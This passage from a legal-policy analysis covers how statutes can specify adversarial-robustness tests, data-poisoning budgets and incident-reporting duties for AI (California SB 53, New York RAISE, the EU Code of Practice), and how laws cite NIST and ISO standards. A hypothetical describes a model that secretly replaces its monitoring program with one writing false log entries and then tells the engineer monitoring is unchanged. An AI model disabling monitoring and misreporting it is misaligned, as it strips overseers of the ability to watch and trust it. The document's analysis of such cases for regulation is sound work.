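For an image classifier, the budget can be a number. Suppose the scan reader receives images in which each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 4,095 (white), and the legislature is worried about the clinic that wants extra recalls. An illustrative clause, with placeholder numbers:

> An independent tester shall receive a working copy of the system and a description of its design and defences, but not the model's internal numbers. For each of 400 scans of healthy women that the system has cleared, the tester may submit up to 10,000 altered versions, changing no pixel's brightness by more than 40 steps. The provider fails the test if the tester makes the system recall more than 28 of the 400 women.

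The working copy and the description are the access, the 10,000 versions and 40 steps are the budget, and the recall of a healthy woman is the goal. In symbols, an altered scan x′ is within the limit if

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 40

where i runs over all the pixels. A computer can check this in a fraction of a second, so nobody has to argue about whether a change was "small".

The figure of 28 comes from the Wilson interval used for the detection rate. If the tester succeeds on 28 of 400 scans, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 4.9% to 9.9%. With 29 successes, the upper end of the interval exceeds 10%. A provider that passes has therefore shown that this tester would succeed on fewer than one in ten such scans.

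The result applies only to this tester, which is a serious limitation. The interval allows for luck in the choice of scans but not for the tester's skill, and a better tester might have succeeded on 200. In an ordinary accuracy test, adding cases brings the result closer to the system's true accuracy. Here, if the tester is poor, even 40,000 scans would only measure more precisely what a poor tester can do. So although a failed test proves that the system is weak, a pass is much weaker evidence that it is strong.

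The regulator should choose the tester, because a provider would have an incentive to choose a bad one. The tester must also be free to design attacks against the system's particular defences, so the clause requires a description of them. The developers of most of the twelve chatbot defences that the 2025 team got past had reported attack success rates near zero in their own tests.

For some limits, a provider can offer a mathematical proof instead. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed that randomised smoothing could guarantee that no change up to a stated size would alter a classifier's answer. At one such size, their classifier's answer was both correct and guaranteed for 49% of the images in a standard collection of photographs. The guarantee covers every attack within the limit, so a statute should accept it in place of the attack test. But their proof limited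 the combined change across all pixels, and a proof for one kind of limit doesn't automatically meet another. Such methods also tend to reduce accuracy on unaltered images, so the provider would still have to pass the ordinary detection test with the same version of the classifier.

### Choosing realistic limits

The 40-step limit is precise but somewhat artificial. Shifting the whole scan sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a radiologist, but it can change a pixel's brightness at the edge of the breast by hundreds of steps. The clause excludes such a shift, so a system could pass the test and still be easy to fool with one. A drafter can add permitted changes, such as shifts of up to five pixels and rotations of up to two degrees, but each addition makes the test longer and the list will never be complete.

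A limit on visible change also works only if someone looks at the scans. If no radiologist sees them before the software does, the clinic doesn't need to be subtle. It could submit another woman's scan, and no classifier can defend against that. The useful duty in this case is to have the scanner sign each image digitally, so that the system can reject any image changed afterwards. This is conventional cybersecurity, which prEN 18282 leaves to other standards.

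The number of tries in the test should match the number possible in real use. If customers can submit a million scans a day, a test with 10,000 tries per scan is too easy. The law could let the provider propose a smaller number if the product enforces the same cap on its customers, which would also make real attacks harder.

The tester's access to the model should also match real use. The clause withholds the model's internal numbers because the clinic doesn't have them. If the provider publishes them, or installs the whole model on the clinic's computers, the tester should receive them. A drafter who is unsure how much an attacker knows should assume more, because secrets leak and attackers who cannot see inside a model can sometimes train an imitation and practise on that.

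For data poisoning, the natural budget is the amount of training data the attacker controls, and a fixed number of documents or images is a safer unit than a percentage. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to put a hidden fault into language models of four sizes, even though the largest had trained on far more text than the smallest. The fault was harmless and only made the models produce gibberish, and other faults may need more documents. Still, a rule that required resistance to an attacker with 0.1% of the data would require a large model to withstand many more planted documents than a small one, for no good reason.

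Someone who wants to harm a particular patient would try to hide her tumour, and a system that resists false recalls may still be easy to fool in this way. It therefore needs a separate test, in which the 400 scans would have to show confirmed cancers. Such scans take far longer to collect than healthy ones, so a regulator with a small budget might reasonably begin with false recalls, where fraud is profitable.

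Sooner or later someone will succeed against a system that passed. If the successful attack exceeded the stated limits, the provider has not broken the testing rule, but its patients are no safer for that. A second clause could cover the gap:

> A provider that learns of a successful attack on the system shall warn every customer within seven days, whether or not the attack was within the limits of the test. If the attack was within those limits, the provider shall pass a new test within 60 days or withdraw the system.

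The provider must send the warning even if nobody could have prevented the attack, because the provider can always do so. To prove a breach, the regulator needs only the dates on which the provider learned of the attack and sent the warning.

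## Specifying false output, deception and loss of control in general-purpose models

A law can define the duty to warn customers about a successful attack by an event and two dates, without a score. Laws on general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely mostly on duties like this because no single score suits such a model.

The scan reader has one task, so everyone can agree that missing a tumour is a failure. A general-purpose model may translate letters, write software and answer tax questions. Its overall accuracy, like the scan reader's, depends on the mix of cases, but nobody can list all its uses the way a hospital can count its scanners. It therefore has no natural baseline from which to measure a shift in cases or a decline in accuracy.

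AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make failures harder to specify. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. They consider accuracy, consistency and robustness poor proxies for how well an agent does its job, although robustness comes closest. The agent that ran an office vending machine made many linked decisions, and no single wrong output explained its losses.

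The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models don't mention robustness. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers have no explicit duty to make such a model withstand distribution shift unless the model is part of a high-risk system. They suspect the gap is a by-product of the negotiations, since the first draft of the Act did not address general-purpose models.

Legislators in California, New York and the EU have instead defined events developers must report and documents they must write. The numbers in these laws measure the size of the model, the company or the disaster, not how well the model works.

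### California's "critical safety incident"

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. Its text, available in an archive of AI laws as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four events:

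- **Theft or tampering:** unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their modification or removal, results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** the model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside any evaluation meant to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

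A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing without meaningful human oversight a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

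Only the deception clause covers an event that has not yet hurt anyone. If a model copied itself to a server abroad and no harm followed, the developer would have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer and the episode demonstrated the increase in risk that the clause requires. The law defines neither "deceptive techniques" nor "loss of control". It is also unclear whether the catastrophe clause covers an attempted mass poisoning that injures three people, when the risk that materialised was of injuring more than 50.

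The same law defines "critical safety incident" slightly differently in its chapter on whistleblowers, where theft of the weights also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. A theft that injured nobody might therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower chapter but not under the chapter that requires a report.

The exception for evaluations is sensible. Developers deliberately give models chances to cheat, and if they had to report every time a model did, they would have a reason to stop testing for it. The exception is also fairly narrow. It does not apply if a model unexpectedly switches off its monitoring during an ordinary coding test, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception.

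Developers have 15 days to report after "discovering" an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report, but face no penalty under this law if they don't.

Large developers must also publish a framework that describes their risk thresholds and safeguards, and they face the same penalty if they don't follow it. A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of not following its framework. As with a declared detection rate, a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

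From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but no one is required to do the same for the definition of "critical safety incident".

### New York's shorter clock

New York's RAISE Act began with a broader definition. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* reports that an early version required developers to report "safety incidents" that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. One category was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the Act close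 to California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists California's four events almost word for word. This change narrowed the law but hardly made it more specific about deception. An inspector can often tell from a transcript whether a user requested something, but applying the word "deceptive" requires judging why the model did it.

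New York's deadline is stricter, though. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, or after learning enough facts to establish a "reasonable belief" that it has. A Californian developer could spend two months studying whether its model's behaviour was deceptive and argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident. In New York, the 72 hours could start while that study was still under way.

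Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) gives New York's regulator a general power to adopt rules "as needed", which it could presumably use to define "deceptive techniques". California gives its agency no comparable power. Both laws may face a federal challenge, because a presidential executive order directs agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

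### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this status above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers must evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The article does not mention deception or loss of control.

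Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. CSET explains that every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An appendix describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is a much better start than the undefined American phrase, because a tester can try to direct, modify or shut down a model.

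Signatories' evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and their safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as attempts to persuade the model to ignore its restrictions. Signatories must also set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. They may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Signatories choose both the tiers and the margin, so this is another duty to meet a threshold they set themselves.

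Measure 7.1 of the Code also requires each provider to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a specification of how it intends the model to operate. The specification must state the model's principles, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. The measure does not itself require the model to follow the specification, but an inspector can at least compare the model's behaviour with it. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests checking the specification for omissions against the provider's advertisements and other safety documents. It also warns that a principle such as not helping to build biological weapons leaves open whether the model may give general facts about them.

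Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Under Article 55(2), signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Other providers must show adequate alternative means of compliance. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so it offers less protection than a harmonised standard would. A breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act, so the Commission would still have to show that the provider had infringed Article 55 or another provision. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

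These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself or through experts, require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

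| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable before any harm | Deception that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk | Same | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model transferring its own weights |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement, depending on the type of incident |
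| Meaning of deception | Undefined | Undefined, but the regulator can make rules | Behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only | None under the Code; under the Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### A falsified log

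Suppose a Californian developer uses its own frontier model to speed up internal software, and a monitoring program records every command the model runs. The model identifies the program as slowing the work down, replaces it with one that writes "no unusual activity" every minute, and reports to the engineer that monitoring is unchanged. Somebody notices two weeks later, and nobody has been harmed. Is this a critical safety incident?

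The developer first has to establish what happened without relying on the log, which the model falsified. A backup of the original program and the model's message to the engineer would prove both the replacement and the false statement. The exception for evaluations does not apply, because the work was an ordinary job.

Deception is harder to prove because the word usually implies an intent to mislead. Courts infer a person's intent from conduct and circumstances, but whether a model has intentions at all is disputed, and a statute should not depend on the answer. The Code avoids the problem by defining deception as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". One false message is weak evidence of systematic behaviour, but the developer can restore the starting conditions and run the job again to see whether the behaviour recurs.

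Say it does so 200 times in each of three versions:

| What the model is told | Runs with a falsified log |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the log | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| The log is important, and a second system keeps a copy | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| The log is important, and no copy exists | 58 of 200 (29%) |

If careless programming had caused the false entries, whether a copy existed should have made little difference. The last version also rules out the explanation that any mention of the log made the model more careful. A court could reasonably call this pattern deceptive without deciding what, if anything, the model wanted. Because the reruns are evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour, the falsified logs in them are not reportable, but they are still evidence about the original event. This evidence is limited because a model may recognise the reruns as tests and behave better in them than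 it did at work.

The model must also have used deception "to subvert" the monitoring. The developer could argue that the model replaced the program to save time and that the loss of monitoring was a side effect. The false message makes this argument less convincing, because the model could have saved time without it.

The claim would probably fail on the last element, "materially increased catastrophic risk". The model was no more dangerous on the day it falsified the log than on the day before. Only the developer's estimate of the danger increased, so the clause makes sense only if it refers to that estimate. Even then, nobody can measure whether the chance of a disaster with more than 50 victims has gone from one in 100,000 to one in 20,000. The developer would argue that the incident involved only a test job on internal software, and the attorney general would reply that the same model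 has access to more important systems, but the word "demonstrates" favours the developer.

The elements are the same in New York. Under the Code, the episode is at most a "near miss", a situation that could have become a serious incident. A near miss may require a provider to reassess its framework, but does not by itself require a report.

A drafter who wanted to hear about this event could leave out both intent and risk. An illustrative clause, with a placeholder number:

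> A developer shall report within 72 hours any occasion on which its model, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, disabled, altered or bypassed a monitoring or access control without permission. The report shall state whether the model gave a false account of what it had done.

An inspector could apply this clause using ordinary records, but it could produce too many reports. If a company runs a million tasks a day and the model bypasses a control in one of every 10,000, the regulator receives 100 reports a day, most of them trivial. Monthly totals would be enough for the trivial cases, with individual reports required only where the model gave a false account or the control protected something important, such as the model's weights.

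### Relying on reports

The argument for event-based duties is that they work without an agreed score and can cover tasks nobody foresaw. Dates and documents are also easier to prove than a detection rate. Brookings, a think tank, describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. Legislatures currently have little basis for choosing a numerical limit on deception.

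The main weakness of a reporting duty is that the developer decides whether an event has occurred and usually holds all the evidence. A company with poor monitoring finds fewer incidents to report, and regulators could mistake the lack of reports for safety. California's whistleblower protection helps, but an employee cannot disclose an event that nobody recorded. Legislation that requires reporting therefore also needs to require monitoring and record-keeping.

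Reports also tend to come late. Three of California's four reportable events require actual harm, and a report does not stop anyone using the model, so a duty to report is not enough where a failure could kill thousands of people. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles of AI governance, finds only partial or vague alignment, and questions whether disclosure is enough for catastrophic risks. The Code goes further because its signatories must not proceed while a risk is unacceptable. The Commission can also order a recall under the AI Act.

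### False statements as a legal category

False output needs different treatment because it is so common that reporting every wrong answer would be useless. It also differs from deception. The vending-machine agent that Gardhouse and colleagues describe once offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The offer was false, but one false claim doesn't show a systematic pattern of deception. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk covers only statements by the developer, not by its model.

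In Europe, complainants have challenged false output under data-protection law. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". In 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error. In 2025 the group supported a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. The false story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

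OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A task force of European data-protection authorities concluded in 2024 that such warnings help with transparency but do not satisfy the accuracy principle, partly because users are likely to take the answers as fact. The same year, Hamburg's authority argued that a language model does not store personal data. On that view, a person can demand correction of an output but not of the model, which may repeat the error. Britain's regulator says the required accuracy depends on the purpose, so a tool for writing fiction needs less than one that people use to find facts. A chatbot that does both again lacks a clear baseline for judging its accuracy.

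Even if the complainants are right, the principle covers only information about identifiable people, so a wrong birthday could breach it but a wrong dose in a general answer about a medicine could not. It also applies to each piece of data and sets no acceptable error rate.

A rate is possible, but the drafter has to define what it counts. If 2% of a chatbot's individual statements are false and each answer contains ten, about 18% of answers contain at least one false statement, assuming that the errors are independent:

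1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

A provider could truthfully advertise either figure. (An advertised hallucination rate led to a settlement between Texas and a medical software company in 2024.)

How refusals are counted matters just as much. In 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its models on a set of short factual questions. One answered 24% correctly, 75% wrongly and declined 1%. The other answered 22% correctly, 26% wrongly and declined 52%. The first scored slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

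Somebody also has to decide what is true. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues divided biographies written by ChatGPT into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia, which supported 58%. An unsupported fact is not necessarily false, since Wikipedia has gaps. For contested subjects such as politics, a legal test of truth would give the government power over opinion, much as China's pass rates do. The test should therefore be limited to subjects with a reference work that most people accept. An illustrative clause, again with a placeholder number:

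> A provider that advertises a model for answering questions about medicines shall publish the share of answers that contain at least one false statement and the share of questions that the model declined. The regulator shall choose at least 1,000 questions and name in advance the reference work used to decide whether a statement is false.

A general-purpose model has no specific purpose of its own, so the clause relies on the use that the provider advertises. A provider could avoid the duty by not advertising this use, even if it knew that thousands of people asked about medicines every day. The clause should therefore also apply once the provider's own records show that such questions are common.

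## Referring to NIST and ISO standards in American law

The clause on medicines used an outside reference work to decide which statements are false. American laws rely on outside documents for much more than this, because specialists such as boiler engineers know more about their subject than legislators do and have usually written the rules already. For AI, state legislators have mostly relied on a NIST framework and an ISO standard.

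A law can refer to such a document in four ways, which differ in force:

| Form of reference | If a company ignores the document | If it follows the document |
|---|---|---|
| Binding incorporation | It breaks the law | It has met that requirement |
| Recognised standard | It must show in some other way that it meets the requirement | The regulator normally accepts this as evidence |
| Safe harbour | It breaks no law but loses a defence | It has a defence or a presumption in its favour |
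| Duty to consider | It may have to explain why | It has better evidence that it acted reasonably |

Kansas's binding boiler rules adopted the 1983 editions of the American boiler code, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas in *North Amer. Safety Valve Industries v. Wolgast* (1987). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of recognised standards for medical devices, and a manufacturer can declare that it meets one or prove its case another way. Since 2018, Ohio has offered a safe harbour to businesses that suffer a data breach, if their security programme reasonably conforms to a named framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law contained both a duty to consider such frameworks and a safe harbour.

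### A dated edition that people can read

A federal agency that wants to make an outside document binding must follow the procedure for incorporation by reference, which Bremer (2013) calls a "term of art" for codifying material published elsewhere by referring to it. The agency needs approval from the Director of the Federal Register, the government's official gazette.

According to the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), an agency proposing a rule must summarise the document it wants to incorporate and explain how people can obtain it. The agency must also request formal approval at least 20 working days before submitting the final rule, and put a copy of the document on file. The eCFR's *What is the proper language of incorporation?* requires the final wording to give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, and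 to state that the document is a requirement. A rule that told companies to "take account of NIST guidance" would meet almost none of these conditions.

Approval to incorporate a standard by reference covers only one edition. To adopt the next, the agency must publish a notice and amend its regulation. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, lists updating among the issues they often face. Kansas was still using the 1983 boiler code in 1987. An AI standard that is four years old now would date from around ChatGPT's release.

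An incorporated document must also be "reasonably available" to the people it affects. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) responded to a petition to define that phrase, but the regulation still doesn't define it and only requires an explanation of how people can get a copy. A document can therefore qualify even if it costs money. NIST's framework is free, while ISO sells its AI standard for around 200 Swiss francs, which is trivial for a software company but may deter a job applicant who wants to know what an employer should have done.

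Copyright rulings have given readers some help in getting access to standards incorporated into law. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that posts standards online. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held that non-commercial posting of standards that agencies had incorporated into law was fair use. The standards bodies had produced no economic analysis showing harm, although copies had been online for 15 years. A federal trial judge in Philadelphia took a similar view in 2024, when he refused ASTM a preliminary injunction against UpCodes, a commercial website.

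The 2023 ruling did not end the copyright in those standards, and it gives less support for copying standards cited through the weaker forms of reference. In an earlier decision in the same case, the appeals court had suggested that copying is harder to justify when people can comply with the law without reading the standard, as they could if it were cited only in an optional defence. A drafter can avoid this dispute by citing only those private standards that their publishers let anyone read online for free.

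### "The most recent edition"

The federal procedure does not bind state legislatures, which often cite the latest version of a document so that they don't have to update the statute each time the document is revised. In some states this is unconstitutional, because only the legislature may make law and this lets whoever revises the document change it.

In *Protz v. Workers Compensation Appeals Board* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the whole section of a statute that told doctors to rate work injuries by "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association, a private body. Mary Ann Protz had injured her knee at work in 2007, and the guide's sixth edition put her impairment at 10%. Because that was below 50%, her employer applied to limit how long she could receive benefits. The legislature had passed the statute in 1996, when the guide was in its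 fourth edition, so it could not have known what the sixth would contain.

Courts elsewhere have also objected to laws that rely on government documents. *The Myth of the State Nondelegation Doctrines* (Postell, 2022) describes a 1978 Arizona ruling against a welfare law that relied on federal rules yet to be written, and a 1995 Oklahoma ruling against a law that tied wages to rates set by the US Department of Labor. In most states, a law avoids this problem if it refers to a fixed version of a document, because the legislature has in effect enacted that text itself.

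These rulings are narrow. Postell finds that most state courts, including Arizona's, readily let legislatures delegate power to state agencies, and that they are stricter mostly in special cases, such as when a law adopts future editions of a standard or delegates power to a private body. Some courts allow the adoption of future editions too. In *Minn. Auto. Dealers Ass'n v. Minn. Pollution Control Agency*, a Minnesota court upheld a state rule that adopted California's vehicle-emission standards "as amended".

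Private standards bodies face an extra test in Texas, whose Supreme Court weighs eight factors when a law gives power to a private party. Some of these would favor an ISO committee, which has expertise and does not apply the law to individuals or define crimes. But the court also considers whether the private party has a financial interest and whether the people affected are represented. ISO sells its standards, many committee members work for companies that would have to follow them, and affected people such as job applicants rarely attend committee meetings.

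Legislatures can fix this problem by specifying which edition of a standard applies. After *Protz*, Pennsylvania legislators proposed replacing "most recent edition" with "the sixth edition", as LexisNexis (2017) reported, and the legislature enacted a fixed edition the following year. In an Illinois rule, the Illinois General Assembly's *Incorporation by Reference*, one sentence excludes "new amendments or editions after the date specified" for every standard the rule cites. With either approach, someone has to remember to update the law.

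### What NIST and ISO require

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. It has four parts: govern (decide who is responsible), map (describe the system and its setting), measure (test and monitor it) and manage (deal with the risks found). Together they contain 72 short statements of what an organisation should do or achieve. According to an appendix, training data may become outdated and drift may require more frequent maintenance, so NIST plainly had distribution shift in mind.

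The most relevant statement is Measure 2.5, which calls for evidence that the system is "valid and reliable" and for documentation of "limitations of the generalizability beyond the conditions under which the technology was developed".

Suppose the provider of the scan reader writes that "performance may vary on scanners not represented in our data". That documents a limitation, and an inspector would struggle to say that Measure 2.5 required more, even though the hospital still doesn't know that the reader misses a quarter of tumours on scanner B. The first half of Measure 2.5 gives no test for "valid and reliable". As with Colorado's insurance rule, a missing document may be the only breach an inspector could prove without dispute.

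NIST designed the framework to work this way. The text says that its actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation must decide how many missed tumours are too many. This becomes a problem when a statute makes the outcome of a case depend on "compliance" with such a document.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is closer to legal language than the NIST framework because it uses the word "shall". It specifies a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work. The organisation must assess its risks, decide what to monitor and how, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, including one on monitoring systems in operation. An organisation can leave out a control if it records a justification. Outside auditors can certify that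 an organisation meets the standard, whereas the NIST framework has no official certification.

A buyer may overestimate what a certificate proves about the product. Suppose the provider decides to check the scan reader's detection rate every month and to investigate if it falls below 70%. It carries out every check, files every result and passes its audit. At a hospital with only B machines, the reader detects 75% of tumours, so the provider never investigates. The auditor could question whether 70% was sensible, but the standard gives no better figure.

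Both documents can still improve safety. A company that has to make someone responsible for monitoring will probably notice a shift sooner than one that has never considered the problem. Following the documents is therefore reasonable evidence of care, but it cannot show that a system works on a new scanner.

### Colorado's experiment

Colorado linked both documents to a duty of care. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system) to take "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It exempted systems that a federal agency such as the FDA had approved, so it would mostly not have applied to the scan reader.

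Suppose an employer in Denver ranks job applications with software trained on American CVs. In March the employer starts advertising abroad, and the software ranks graduates of foreign universities too low. The change in applicants is a distribution shift, and the low rankings may amount to discrimination by national origin.

The Act required the employer to assess the software's impact once a year, and again within 90 days after an "intentional and substantial modification". The definition of that phrase covered only deliberate changes to the system, so the change in applicants did not trigger a new assessment. If the employer had completed its annual assessment in February, the next was not due for another 11 months. The employer still had a general duty of care in the meantime, but if it had followed the Act's procedures, it was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney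 general rebutted that presumption.

The Act used the frameworks in two places. First, it required a deployer's risk-management programme to be "reasonable considering" several things, including the deployer's size and the guidance in the latest NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable document. Because the deployer only had to consider this guidance, an employer could depart from Measure 2.5 and still argue that its programme was reasonable.

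Second, a company had a defence if it discovered and cured a violation, for example through an internal review, and was "otherwise in compliance with" the latest NIST framework *and* ISO/IEC 42001. The company had to prove this. It could show an auditor's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, but nobody could say with confidence what compliance with the NIST framework involved. The defence was also open to companies that followed "another" recognised framework whose standards were at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own requirements. One lesser-known framework could therefore be enough, while a company that had chosen ISO/IEC 42001 had to comply with NIST's framework as well. That may have been a drafting slip, since the duty to consider the same two documents joined them with "or".

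Colorado had cited the "latest version" of NIST's framework in a law against discrimination. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from that framework. A new edition could have changed the test for the defence in Colorado's law without a vote by the state legislature, which is what troubled the judges in Pennsylvania.

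No court ever considered these questions. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to an update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). After xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court, the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the original law that summer, as Lowenstein Sandler reports. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, so the 2024 Act never took effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) notes. The replacement is narrower and will start on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

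The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mentions neither NIST nor ISO. The standards are less necessary there because the bill also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out. Developers must instead describe a system's known limitations and when it should not be used. They must also keep version records for three years and notify deployers of a "material update", which means a new version or other change by the developer that is likely to affect performance. People who receive an adverse decision can ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

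In the Denver example, the foreign applications are not a "material update", because the developer has released nothing new. The Act does not require anyone to check whether the software ranks such applicants badly. If the developer learns that it does, though, the developer arguably has to tell the employer within a reasonable time, because the Act also requires notice of changes to a system's limitations.

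The new law is probably more enforceable than the old one because its duties are mostly about notices and records, but it also demands less. The employer can send every notice on time while its software still ranks foreign graduates too low, and a rejected applicant would then have to rely on ordinary discrimination law. The Act does at least provide that compliance with it is no defence under other laws.

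### Texas's defence

The Texas Legislature kept a reference to NIST in *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026. The law protects a defendant who discovers a violation through feedback from others, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. Only a defendant who relies on an internal review must also "substantially" comply with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the main framework, or with another recognised framework.

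The reference therefore matters less than summaries of the law might suggest. A company that finds a violation by testing its system has the defence whether or not it has read any NIST document. The profile covers systems that generate content such as text and images, so it fits a chatbot better than the Denver employer's ranking software. A company with ranking software would do better to rely on the main framework.

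More importantly, the Texas law's defence protects companies from liability that distribution shift would rarely create. Most of the law's prohibitions on private companies depend on intent, such as developing a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". An unequal effect on different groups does not by itself prove that intent. If the Denver employer moved to Dallas, its software could misjudge every foreign graduate without the employer breaching the law, as long as nobody intended that result. The law also presumes that a person used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although no other section of the chapter mentions such a duty.

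The Texas attorney general's power to investigate is more useful for dealing with distribution shift. After a consumer complains through the official website, the attorney general can demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations and a description of how the company monitors it after deployment. But this works only if the company has such records, and the Texas law doesn't require it to create them.

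Under a statute that copies the Texas wording, a defendant who met last year's profile but not this year's could also cite *Protz* to argue that the legislature had no power to adopt the new profile in advance. Ohio's data-breach law gives businesses a year to adapt after a framework changes, which eases the practical problem but does not answer the constitutional objection.

### The medical-device rule

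A management standard can work well in a law that supplies what the standard lacks. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rule for medical devices has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard on how manufacturers design, make and monitor them. The rule names the 2016 edition, which people can read online for free. A manufacturer that does not comply risks having its products classed as "adulterated", which allows the government to seize them or ask a court to stop their sale.

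ISO 13485 also sets no pass mark for detecting tumours, but it requires the manufacturer to write a validation plan with methods, acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, statistical techniques and a rationale for the sample size. Suppose the plan for the scan reader requires 90% detection on each scanner, but the file shows that the scan reader was approved after achieving only 75% on scanner B. An inspector can establish the breach from two pages of the manufacturer's own records. Leaving acceptance criteria out of the plan is also a breach.

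The manufacturer could still write a plan that is easy to meet, just as it could declare a detection rate that is easy to meet. The FDA guards against this mainly through a review that is separate from the quality rule. It examines evidence about most devices of this kind before sale, and it can refuse a scan reader whose results are too weak. The quality rule then helps to ensure that the manufacturer keeps making the product the FDA reviewed. Colorado's 2024 Act had no such review, so it relied on the NIST and ISO frameworks for more than they were intended to do.

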